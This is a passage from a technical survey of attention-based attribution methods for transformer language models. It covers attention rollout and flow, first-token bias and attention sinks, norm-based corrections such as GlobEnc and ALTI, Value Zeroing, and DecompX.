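In the two-token example, the Shapley values differ from the flow scores, which are 0.35 for token 1 and 0.75 for token 2. Each flow score is the amount that token can carry alone, but together the tokens carry only 1, because only 1 leaves the output position. The Shapley value of token 1 is therefore the average of 0.35 and 1 − 0.75, which is 0.30, and that of token 2 is 0.70.

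Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute one flow for the whole network instead of a separate one for each token, but this flow is not unique. In the example, token 1 can receive anything from 0.25 to 0.35 while the total stays at 1, so its score depends on which solution the algorithm returns. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, report that multiple solutions are common in practice. They add a small penalty that grows as the flow through any connection approaches its limits, which leaves one solution, and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Metzger and colleagues keep a separate flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. By definition, a token then adds the same amount to whichever group it joins, and they themselves call the result trivial.

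In every version, the payoff is an amount of flow in a graph of attention weights. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard it as reflecting the model's confidence. But when the prediction comes from a single position, the total is always 1, whether the prediction is confident or doubtful, because the rollout proportions already deliver all the flow that can leave that position.

They also suggest that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the answer. The Shapley axioms guarantee only that a token with no effect on the total flow scores zero. Any conclusion about the answer also requires assuming that attention weights measure how much information passes between tokens.

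## Why rollout favours the first token in language models

Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will favour early tokens in decoders. This happens because the causal mask lets every position attend to the first token, but only the last position attend to the last token. They advise users to "normalize based on the receptive field of attention" before applying the methods to a decoder, but give no formula and report no test. The bias is large, and it appears even if no layer of the model gives the first token extra weight.

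### Three tokens with uniform attention

Take three tokens, and let every position spread its attention evenly over the positions it can see. With rollout's usual residual share of one half, the matrix for one layer is

$$A = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12 I = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac34&0\\ \tfrac16&\tfrac16&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}$$

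The model predicts from position 3, so the scores are in the last row. Multiplying $A$ by itself once per layer gives:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Rollout favours the first token because the matrix is triangular. Each step of a route back through the layers either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so a route that reaches it stays there. The diagonal entries, 1, 3/4 and 2/3, are the shares of weight that stay at each position in one layer. Over twelve layers, the shares that stay fall to 0.03 at position 2 and 0.008 at position 3, but remain 1 at position 1. After $L$ layers, token 3 scores $(2/3)^L$, token 2 scores $2\,[(3/4)^L - (2/3)^L]$, and token 1 gets the rest.

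This error would be easy to miss in the prompt about Alice and Bob. With thirteen tokens and the twelve layers of the smallest GPT-2, uniform attention gives the first token a rollout score of 0.82. That token is "Alice", so the heatmap would look right. If the prompt began "Bob and Alice went to the store" and continued as before, the answer would still be "Alice", but "Bob" would get the score of 0.82.

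Dividing each token's score by the number of positions that can attend to it is the obvious way to normalise by the receptive field, but it doesn't remove the bias. In the three-token example, the divisors are 3, 2 and 1, and the scores after twelve layers become 0.31, 0.02 and 0.01, so token 1 still has 91 per cent of the total. Applying the same divisors to the attention weights in every layer, and rescaling the rows to sum to 1, lowers token 1's score only to 0.84, because the matrices are still triangular. Leaving out token 1 and rescaling the other two scores gives token 2 a share of 86 per cent, so the bias moves to the next token.

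One could instead divide each token's score by the score it would get under uniform attention at the same depth. This removes the bias in this example by construction. But with thirteen tokens and twelve layers, the last token's score under uniform attention is only 0.0006, so dividing by it would multiply the token's score, and any error in it, by about 1,700.

### The collapse theorem

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the collapse doesn't depend on uniform attention. Their model has one attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward layers, and the basic theorem also leaves out position encodings. Let $P^{(t)}$ be the product of the attention matrices of layers 0 to $t$. Then for every position $i$,

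$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1, \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices stay below some fixed size in all layers, and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded however many layers there are.

These assumptions keep the vectors, and therefore the scores before the softmax, within a fixed range. The softmax then gives every position the mask allows a weight of at least some $\varepsilon > 0$. In each layer, positions from $j$ onwards therefore place at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of their weight on the $j-1$ positions before them. The mask prevents any of this weight from returning, so the share left at $j$ or later shrinks by at least a fraction $(j-1)\varepsilon$ in every layer.

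The limit gives little information about how far the collapse has gone in a model of ordinary depth. With 1,000 tokens, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 1/1,000, since the last position's weights sum to 1. After 32 layers, the bound for the second token is therefore at least 0.97, which hardly restricts its score. The actual product may collapse much faster, as it did in the small example, but finding out requires computing it.

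Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to two other masks:

- **Sliding window.** Each position sees only the $w$ most recent positions, itself included. The product still converges to the first token of the whole text, but more slowly, because information needs several layers to travel that far. With 1,000 tokens and a window of 100, it needs at least 11.
- **Prefix.** The first $K$ tokens are visible to every position, including each other. The product converges to these $K$ tokens as a group, and each of them keeps a share above some fixed minimum.

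Position encodings can counteract the drift toward the first token. One scheme, ALiBi, subtracts $m$ times the distance between two positions from the attention score, so that heads give more weight to recent tokens. The weight of a route from position $i$ back to position $j$ through $t+1$ layers is multiplied by about $e^{-m(i-j)}$, however the route divides the distance into steps. But the number of such routes, $\binom{t+i-j}{i-j}$, grows with distance. Wu and colleagues show that the routes' combined weight is greatest at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens, where the two effects balance. For $m = 0.8$, that is about 10 tokens back at $t = 12$ and 26 at $t = 32$. Rotating the queries and keys has a similar but weaker effect.

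To check whether the bias affects what a network can do, they also trained small attention-only networks to look up the label of an item in a list, with the correct item equally likely to be at any position. In the tests, the same item appeared twice in the list, and only one copy had the right label. The networks did better when the right label was near the start, and this preference grew with the number of layers. So at least in networks without residual connections, the bias towards early tokens is partly a property of the computation, not only of rollout.

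### Attention sinks

In trained language models, the first token is often an attention sink, which draws attention whatever its content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The share was 73 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter model. The first token in these models is a marker that opens every text and has no content of its own.

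Attention sinks speed up the collapse. If 46 per cent of heads put at least 0.8 of their attention on the first token, its average weight over all heads is at least 0.37. If this holds for every position in every layer and the residual share is one half, each layer multiplies the other tokens' combined share of the rollout score by at most 0.816. After the 32 layers of the smallest Llama 3.1, that share is at most about 0.15 per cent.

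Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. Repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions increasingly similar, until the model can no longer distinguish them. A head with nothing to contribute can avoid this mixing by attending to a token with a small value vector, which adds almost nothing to the head's output. For example, one first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest.

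Several of their experiments fit this account. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the opening marker. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text but with different context lengths. The models trained with 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, and longer contexts generally produced more, although the models reached similar losses.

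Attention sinks can form without a fixed opening marker. A model trained without one formed sinks on whatever token came first, in 65 per cent of heads (counting those above 0.3). A model trained with the marker always in first place formed them in 91 per cent. When the marker was removed at test time, that model's sinks disappeared and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) examines how a model builds a sink rather than why the sink is useful. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with the key at position $j$ raises or lowers the attention score for $j$ by the same amount for every query. This dot product is very large for position 1 because the first feed-forward layer turns that position's encoding into a vector with a few huge entries. The key matrices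 of later layers then convert those entries into a key that points in the same direction as the bias.

To test this, they changed one part at a time and measured the average attention from the second half of 40-token texts to position 1, in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
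| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |

The sink in GPT-2 depends on the position, not the word there. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many other architectures lack a query bias or learned position vectors and still have sinks, so sinks must form in different ways in different models. A correction that disables one of these parts may therefore not work in another model.

Wu and colleagues connect sinks to their theorem. Earlier experiments had found that sinks form on the first token of the whole text under a sliding window, and on all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask. In each case, the product of attention matrices converges to the same tokens. This match suggests a link, but the theorem holds even if every layer attends uniformly, so it cannot by itself explain why a single head gives one token 80 per cent of its attention.

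### Measuring the residual share

If rollout were right, today's deep models would predict almost everything from their first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace much of the discrepancy to the residual share. Instead of leaving out the residual connection, as Wu and colleagues do, or fixing its share at one half, they measure the share in each layer. If $X$ is the residual stream before attention, $U$ is what attention adds to it, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector (here taken over all positions together), attention's share is

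$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X+U\rVert + \lVert U\rVert - \lVert X\rVert}{2\,\lVert X+U\rVert}$$

This is a Shapley value with two players. It averages the length of $U$ alone and the length $U$ adds to $X$, then divides that average by the total. The layer's matrix is then $(1-\lambda)I + \lambda W$, where $W$ is the attention matrix.

Suppose that $X$ has length 10 and $U$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $X$. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.05, instead of the usual 0.5. In the three-token example, this changes the scores after twelve layers from 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 to 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67. The last token now has the highest score and the middle token the lowest.

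Herasimchyk and colleagues also extend the collapse theorem to models with residual connections. Under similar assumptions, the product still collapses onto the first token if the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers grows without limit as layers are added. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some of their weight. Any fixed $\lambda$ above zero, including one half, therefore leads to collapse with enough layers. A real model has a finite number of layers, so the theorem does not determine its scores, but a small sum means that the collapse has not gone far.

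They tested the method on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Five use ALiBi (Falcon, two MPT models and two BLOOM models), and five rotate their queries and keys in most or all layers (three Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3). They cut texts from three collections to 256 tokens, computed how strongly the predicted token's probability responds to a change in each embedding, and averaged the results by position. The curves were typically U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle.

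The Wasserstein distance between such a curve and a rollout curve is the average distance that score has to move to turn one into the other, measured here as a fraction of the text's length. A distance of 0.6 means that rollout places the influence, on average, more than half the text's length from where it belongs.

| Compared with | Attention only | Share of one half | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
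| Gradients, 256 tokens, mean of 30 settings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Effect of setting each embedding to zero, 256 tokens, mean of ten models | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, ALiBi models | 0.45–0.82 | 0.15–0.49 | 0.07–0.16 |
| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, other models | 0.67–0.76 | 0.55–0.74 | 0.04–0.12 |

The two measures of influence differ by 0.06 on average, so the remaining error at 256 tokens is not much larger than the uncertainty about the target. At 2,048 tokens the measured share still did best for every model, but its lead was sometimes small, as with the smaller BLOOM model, where the distances were 0.14 versus 0.15.

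The formula used to measure the share also matters. On one of the collections, a simpler formula, the length of $U$ divided by the sum of the two lengths, gave a mean distance of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the Shapley version.

Herasimchyk and colleagues then multiplied everything that attention adds to the stream by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models, and used rollout to predict how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change. The predicted direction was right in all 24 cases, though in four of them the measured change was too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. Rollout predicted that weakening attention in the smaller BLOOM model would raise the share of the last 26 positions by 8.4 percentage points, but it rose by only 2.3.

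These results describe a position's average influence over many texts, not the reasons for one prediction. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content from the attention scores, so their rollout gives the same curve for every text of a given length, and cannot distinguish "Alice and Bob" from "Bob and Alice". For the other models, they could not separate position from content, and used average contributions that also take the value vectors into account. All three columns of the table use the same attention matrices for a given model, so the improvement comes from the residual share. But the experiments don't show whether a measured share would make rollout rank the tokens of a single prompt correctly.

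### Attention flow in decoders

Attention flow has a milder version of the problem. In the three-token example, each token's flow stops changing after five layers, at 1 for token 1, 0.83 for token 2 and 0.67 for token 3. Token 3 keeps its 0.67 at any depth because flow does not multiply the capacities along a route. The first token still ranks highest, since more routes lead to it.

Metzger and colleagues adapted attention flow to decoders. In their graph, each token connects only to itself and to later tokens. To remove the effect of position, they require every token to score $c$ when every connection has capacity $c$. However, in the divisor they print, $1 + (O - (n - m)) - m$, the token's position $m$ cancels out, leaving $1 + O - n$, so dividing by it cannot change how the tokens rank within one prediction.

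Dividing each token's flow by the size of its receptive field, the number of positions that can attend to it, meets their condition. If every capacity is $c$ and there are at least two layers, a token can send $c$ through each of those positions, so its flow is $c$ times their number, and the division gives $c$ for every token. But real attention weights sum to 1 at each position, so early positions, which have fewer tokens to attend to, give each one more weight. Dividing by receptive field size therefore overcorrects flow, although it undercorrected rollout. In the three-token example with uniform attention, dividing the flows by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, which reverses the ranking.

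Metzger and colleagues tested GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, and found that the first token had the largest flow whatever the text was. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from Reddit's many very short posts. That would not explain the same pattern in GPT-2, where the causal mask and attention sinks are more likely causes.

Comparing predictions can still be informative, because a bias that is similar at every step partly cancels out. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", the flow from "profession" rose sharply at the step where the model produced "doctor".

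## Correcting attention weights for value vectors, residual connections and feed-forward layers

Measuring the residual share replaces one assumed number in rollout, but the calculation still omits the value vectors, output matrices, normalisation and feed-forward layers. Researchers added these step by step between 2020 and 2023, mostly in work on BERT and related models. Most of their methods compute a better contribution matrix for each layer and then multiply the matrices, as rollout does.

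### The length of what a head adds

A head's output at position $i$ is a sum with one weighted vector per source position, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes replacing the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length (norm) of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$. In the earlier example of weights 0.9 and 0.1 on vectors of length 0.1 and 5, the norms are 0.09 and 0.5, which lowers the first position's share from 90 to 15 per cent.

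For a layer with several heads, the method adds the heads' vectors from position $j$ before computing the length of the sum. If two heads contribute opposite vectors from the same position, the sum is zero, whereas rollout's average over heads would count both attention weights.

This changed the interpretation of BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each passage in the input. The separator receives very large attention weights, and Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a head attends to it when there is nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the separator's transformed vectors are short, so its contribution is small despite the large weights. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. The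 separator therefore works much like an attention sink in a language model.

Rarer words also tend to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights showed almost no relation to rarity (0.06). A heatmap of the weights therefore does not show one way BERT reduces the contribution of common words like "the".

Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation system to check the scores against human judgement, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest score at the step where the decoder reads the English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent when the scores were attention weights and 25.0 per cent when they were norms. Two programs built for aligning words had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. Finding the best layer normally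 requires the human alignments, but here it was also the layer with the largest average norm. When they instead used the step at which the decoder produces the English word, the layer with the largest average norm had an error rate of 83.0 per cent, against 41.4 per cent for the best layer.

### How much mixing remains

A year later the same group added the residual connection and normalisation. In BERT, each layer adds the attention output to the stream and then normalises the sum, while most current language models normalise only the copy that the heads read. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the sum as $y = \sum_j y_j$, where $y_j$ is the vector from position $j$ and $y_i$ also includes the old stream $x_i$. LayerNorm then splits without any approximation:

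$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of the whole sum, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The split is exact because subtracting the mean is linear and every term uses the divisor from the actual forward pass. Removing a term would also change the divisor, so the split can't be used to predict the result of removing one.

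To measure mixing, they add up the terms from all other positions, take the length of that sum, and compare it with the length of the position's own term:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{terms from } j \neq i \rVert}{\lVert \text{terms from } j \neq i \rVert + \lVert \text{term from } i \rVert}$$

The average of this mixing ratio falls as the calculation takes in more of the layer:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
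|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights and a residual share of one half (rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout thus overstates the mixing in one layer of BERT by a factor of about two and a half. The vectors that attention adds are much shorter than the residual vectors they are added to, and the learned rescaling in LayerNorm shrinks them further. The mixing ratio per layer was lower in larger models, at 15 per cent in BERT-large compared with 37 per cent in the smallest version. It was higher at masked positions, at 19 to 30 per cent in the middle and later layers, which makes sense because BERT has to predict a masked word from its context.

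Tokens can mix substantially over many layers even when the ratio in each layer is low. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the residual connection carries a vector that earlier layers have already mixed. A quick calculation supports them. If each of BERT's twelve layers takes 18.8 per cent from other positions, the share of a token's final vector that has never left its own position is $0.812^{12}$, or about 8 per cent.

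The ratio also depends on how one compares two lengths. In decoder tests by Herasimchyk and colleagues, rollout performed worse with a ratio of this simpler kind than with their Shapley formula.

### GlobEnc: rollout with norms

Each matrix of norms describes a single layer, so explaining the output requires combining them. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) multiplied the matrices together, as rollout does. They also took the vectors through the second LayerNorm in each BERT layer, which follows the feed-forward layer. They left out the vector that the feed-forward layer adds, because the layer's nonlinearity prevents an exact split. That vector still affects the scores through the second LayerNorm's divisor.

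They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and compared the scores with gradient times input, using the length of the resulting vector for each token. The tasks were film-review sentiment (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives the mean rank correlations:

| Matrices multiplied | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, residual share of one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
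| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, residual share of one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first LayerNorm | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Value vectors and the residual share account for nearly all the improvement. The collapse in the fifth row shows the risk of correcting only part of the calculation. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two LayerNorms have extreme rescaling weights in the same few entries but in opposite directions. They suspect that the effects largely cancel, so a calculation that stops between the two LayerNorms would give those entries far too much influence.

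These results measure only agreement with gradients. GlobEnc did less well when others tested it by deleting words. On SST-2, its comprehensiveness was 0.174, compared with 0.199 for gradient times input, the measure it had closely matched.

### ALTI: distance to the output

That deletion test comes from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They argue that a vector's length is a poor measure of its contribution to a sum, because it ignores the vector's direction. A few entries with very large values can also dominate a Euclidean length, which squares every entry. Their method, ALTI, scores a vector by how close it lies to the output of the attention block. If $T_{ij}$ is the vector from position $j$ after normalisation and $y_i$ is now the normalised output, then

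$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1\big)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The expression is easier to understand one entry at a time. An entry of $T_{ij}$ that lies between zero and the output's entry adds its full size to the score. One with the opposite sign subtracts its size. One that overshoots the output gets less credit the further it goes. If the total is negative, the score is zero.

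For example, suppose three positions contribute the vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), which add up to (3, 0). Measured by length, their shares are 27, 36 and 36 per cent. ALTI gives everything to the first position because the other two vectors cancel. This is a sensible account of what ended up in the output, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know the effect of removing a vector, since removing the second one alone would change the output to (3, −4).

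ALTI then multiplies the matrices of $c_{ij}$ across layers. Its comprehensiveness scores for BERT were 0.317 on SST-2 and 0.308 on the longer IMDB reviews. Integrated gradients, with a mask baseline and 100 steps, scored 0.223 and 0.214, and rollout scored 0.074 and 0.090. When Ferrando and colleagues replaced distances with lengths again and kept everything else fixed, comprehensiveness on SST-2 fell from 0.300 to 0.134 (both with Euclidean measures). Switching from Euclidean to absolute distance mattered much less, raising the score from 0.300 to 0.317. Adding the second LayerNorm, which GlobEnc needed, made almost no difference to ALTI.

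### Recomputing the layer without one value vector

GlobEnc and ALTI both stop short of the feed-forward layer's output. Mohebbi and colleagues avoid the problem of splitting a nonlinear function by running the layer again. Their method, Value Zeroing, has four steps for each layer and each position $j$:

1. Keep the layer's input and all attention weights from the original run.
2. Set the value vector of position $j$ to zero in every head.
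3. Compute the rest of the layer as usual, including the residual connection, both normalisations and the feed-forward layer.
4. Score $j$'s contribution to each position $i$ by the cosine distance between the new and the old output at $i$.

Zeroing only the token's value vector leaves the attention pattern unchanged, whereas deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the keys and queries, so the heads would attend to other positions. Computing the scores for all $n$ positions in all layers takes about as much computation as $n$ forward passes.

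They tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of the masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [mask] not disgust Anne", "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". Value Zeroing scored such words higher than the other layer-by-layer methods did, and raw attention scored them lower than random scoring would. The norm-based scores that include the residual connection and first LayerNorm were so low for these words that BERT seemed hardly to use them, although it chose the right form 96 per cent of the time.

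Value Zeroing still needs rollout to combine the layers when explaining the final prediction. The resulting scores had a rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word of 0.26 in BERT before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. ALTI's correlations were 0.17 and 0.19, and GlobEnc's were slightly negative. All of these are low, perhaps partly because only one word matters in these sentences, so most of the ranking concerns words that don't matter.

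Zeroing a value vector is also an ablation, so two positions that supply the same information may both score low.

### How a feed-forward layer changes an attention map

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, but it can still change how much each token contributes to that position. After attention, the vector at a position already combines several tokens, and the feed-forward layer can amplify one token's part more than another's. Suppose a position holds (1, 0) from "Alice" and (0, 1) from "Bob", and a feed-forward neuron reads the first entry and adds three times its value back to that entry. The part from "Alice" becomes (4, 0), while the part from "Bob" stays at (0, 1). Measured by length, Alice's share rises from 50 to 80 per cent without any further attention step.

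Kobayashi's group studied this effect in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023), which extends the norm-based maps to the feed-forward layer and the residual connection and normalisation around it. The calculation needs only a forward pass. The group tested causal language models and masked ones like BERT, and found that feed-forward layers change how much each token contributes.

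Including feed-forward layers has only modestly improved explanations of classifications in methods that combine layers with rollout. When Modarressi and colleagues later added the feed-forward layer to GlobEnc, the average drop in probability after masking the top-scored words rose from 0.307 to 0.326 on SST-2 and from 0.498 to 0.533 on MNLI.

### What a length cannot record

All the methods so far reduce each contribution to a non-negative number before they combine layers. This loses information in two places.

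The scores that rollout combines across layers do not record which features a vector carries. Suppose again that a position holds (1, 0) from "Alice" and (0, 1) from "Bob", and that a head in the next layer has a value matrix that reads only the first entry. Everything the head passes on comes from "Alice", but rollout attributes half of it to each token. Rollout also does not account for cancellation. If a token's information reaches the last position by two routes, as (2, 0) and (−2, 0), its total effect there is zero, but rollout adds two positive scores.

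At the output, a length does not reveal whether a contribution supports the predicted token, opposes it or has nothing to do with it. Let the unembedding direction of "Alice" be (1, 0) and that of "Bob" (0, 1), ignoring normalisation. Three vectors of length 2 can have entirely different effects:

| Vector at the last position | Logit of "Alice" | "Alice" minus "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +2 | +2 |
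| (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −2 |

ALTI's distances do take direction into account, but only relative to the output of one attention block. A vector that opposes this output scores zero, and no vector's score depends on which token or class one wants to explain.

### DecompX: carrying the vectors through

Both losses disappear if each token's part remains a vector all the way to the output. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split the stream at every position $i$ into one vector per input token $k$, and update all these vectors in every layer:

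$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}, \qquad \mathrm{Attn}_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\; x_{j \leftarrow k}\, W^h_V W^h_O$$

The second formula has the same structure as rollout, which computes token $k$'s score at position $i$ as $\sum_j A_{ij} R_{jk}$. Both sum over the positions $j$ through which information can pass. But rollout multiplies one proportion by another, while DecompX applies the model's own matrices to a vector. These vectors already contain the effect of every route, including cancellations, so DecompX doesn't need to multiply matrices of scalar weights.

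DecompX treats the attention weights as constants (frozen attention) and splits normalisation as before. For the feed-forward layer, it replaces each neuron's activation function $\varphi$ with a straight line through the origin and the point $(\zeta, \varphi(\zeta))$, where $\zeta$ is the neuron's input. Each token's part of that input is multiplied by $\varphi(\zeta)/\zeta$, so the parts still add up to the neuron's true output. This is the same as applying integrated gradients to the single neuron with a baseline of zero, since the average slope of $\varphi$ between 0 and $\zeta$ is also $\varphi(\zeta)/\zeta$.

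If two tokens contribute 5 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the input and output are both 3, and DecompX passes the contributions through unchanged. If they contribute 2 and −3, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so DecompX assigns zero to both tokens. It does not credit a token for switching a neuron off, even though this neuron would have output 2 without the second token.

The learned constants, or biases, do not belong to any token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of the bias's dot product with each token's vector. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary tests, and other rules are possible. Including the biases makes the scores add up to the logit and hardly affects the results of deletion tests.

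Finally, DecompX takes the vectors through the classifier, using the straight-line rule for its activation function as well. Each token then has a positive or negative score for every class. These are the average drops in probability when a growing share of the top-scored words is masked in BERT, where higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.401 |
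| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.612 |

Keeping only the top 10 per cent of words in SST-2 reviews reduced accuracy by 2.64 percentage points, from 92.89 per cent. The drop was 7.34 points with the next best vector-based method and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

The comparison favours DecompX in one respect, because only its scores had signs showing whether a word supports or opposes the predicted class. The test tracks the probability of that class, so the best strategy is to mask the words that support it and leave those that oppose it. Integrated gradients can also provide signs, but Modarressi and colleagues used the length of each token's attribution vector, which has no sign, and computed it with only about ten steps. Some of the gap therefore reflects the missing signs rather than a less accurate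 explanation of the model.

Their ablations support the same conclusion. Leaving out the classifier hurt results more than leaving out the feed-forward layers or the biases, but the version without a classifier ranks tokens by the length of their vectors, so it also loses the signs of their contributions. The best evidence for carrying vectors through the layers is that it worked better than GlobEnc's rollout even without the feed-forward layers and the biases, and with tokens ranked by vector length.

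### From encoders to language models

Most of this evidence dates from before 2025 and comes from encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, in which every position can attend to every other. Modarressi and colleagues did not test DecompX on GPT-2 because they lacked the computing resources, and Mohebbi and colleagues evaluated Value Zeroing only on encoders. Several of the findings may not carry over to models with a different design. The 19 per cent mixing ratio comes from a design that normalises the residual stream itself in every layer, and GlobEnc's problem with the first LayerNorm has no direct counterpart in a model that normalises only the copies passed to each sublayer.

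The causal mask is a bigger obstacle for the methods that still use rollout. It makes the attention matrix triangular, and correcting the entries does not change that, so the scores from GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing would still drift towards the first token, only more slowly. If each layer of a 32-layer decoder took 18.8 per cent of a position's content from earlier positions, the last token would keep about 0.1 per cent of its own score.

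DecompX has no such drift built in, but storing its vectors takes a lot of memory. For a causal model with 1,000 tokens and a stream of width 4,096, storing every token's part at every position takes about 2 billion numbers per layer, compared with 4 million for the stream itself. Explaining a single logit doesn't require storing these vectors. Once the attention weights, the divisors and the neurons' ratios are fixed, the whole network is linear apart from the biases, so one backward pass gives every token's score as the dot product of its embedding with the gradient. The frozen-attention method of Arora and colleagues works this way.

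Researchers still use the single-layer measures to study how models build their representations. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) adapted both attention norms and Value Zeroing to speech models. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) used Value Zeroing to trace which of several cue words shapes a target word's representation at each layer. The 2026 rollout of Herasimchyk and colleagues also accounts for the value vectors in some decoders. None of these uses requires a sign or a predicted token, because the object of study is a vector inside the model rather than the model's next word.

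## Combining attention with gradients and relevance

Rollout's scores are the same for "Alice" as for "Bob", whereas the gradient of a logit depends on the candidate token. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, used it to decide how much each attention weight should count:

1. Run the model and keep the attention weights of every head in every layer.
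2. Choose an output $f$, such as the logit of "Alice", and compute its derivative with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its derivative, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads. This gives one matrix per layer, $\bar{A}^{(l)}$.
4. Start with $R = I$ and, from the first layer to the last, replace $R$ with $R + \bar{A}^{(l)}R$.
5. Read the scores from the row of the position where the model makes its prediction.

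The derivative brings in most of what rollout leaves out. A head adds the vector $a_{ij}v_jW_O$ from position $j$ to the stream at position $i$, so

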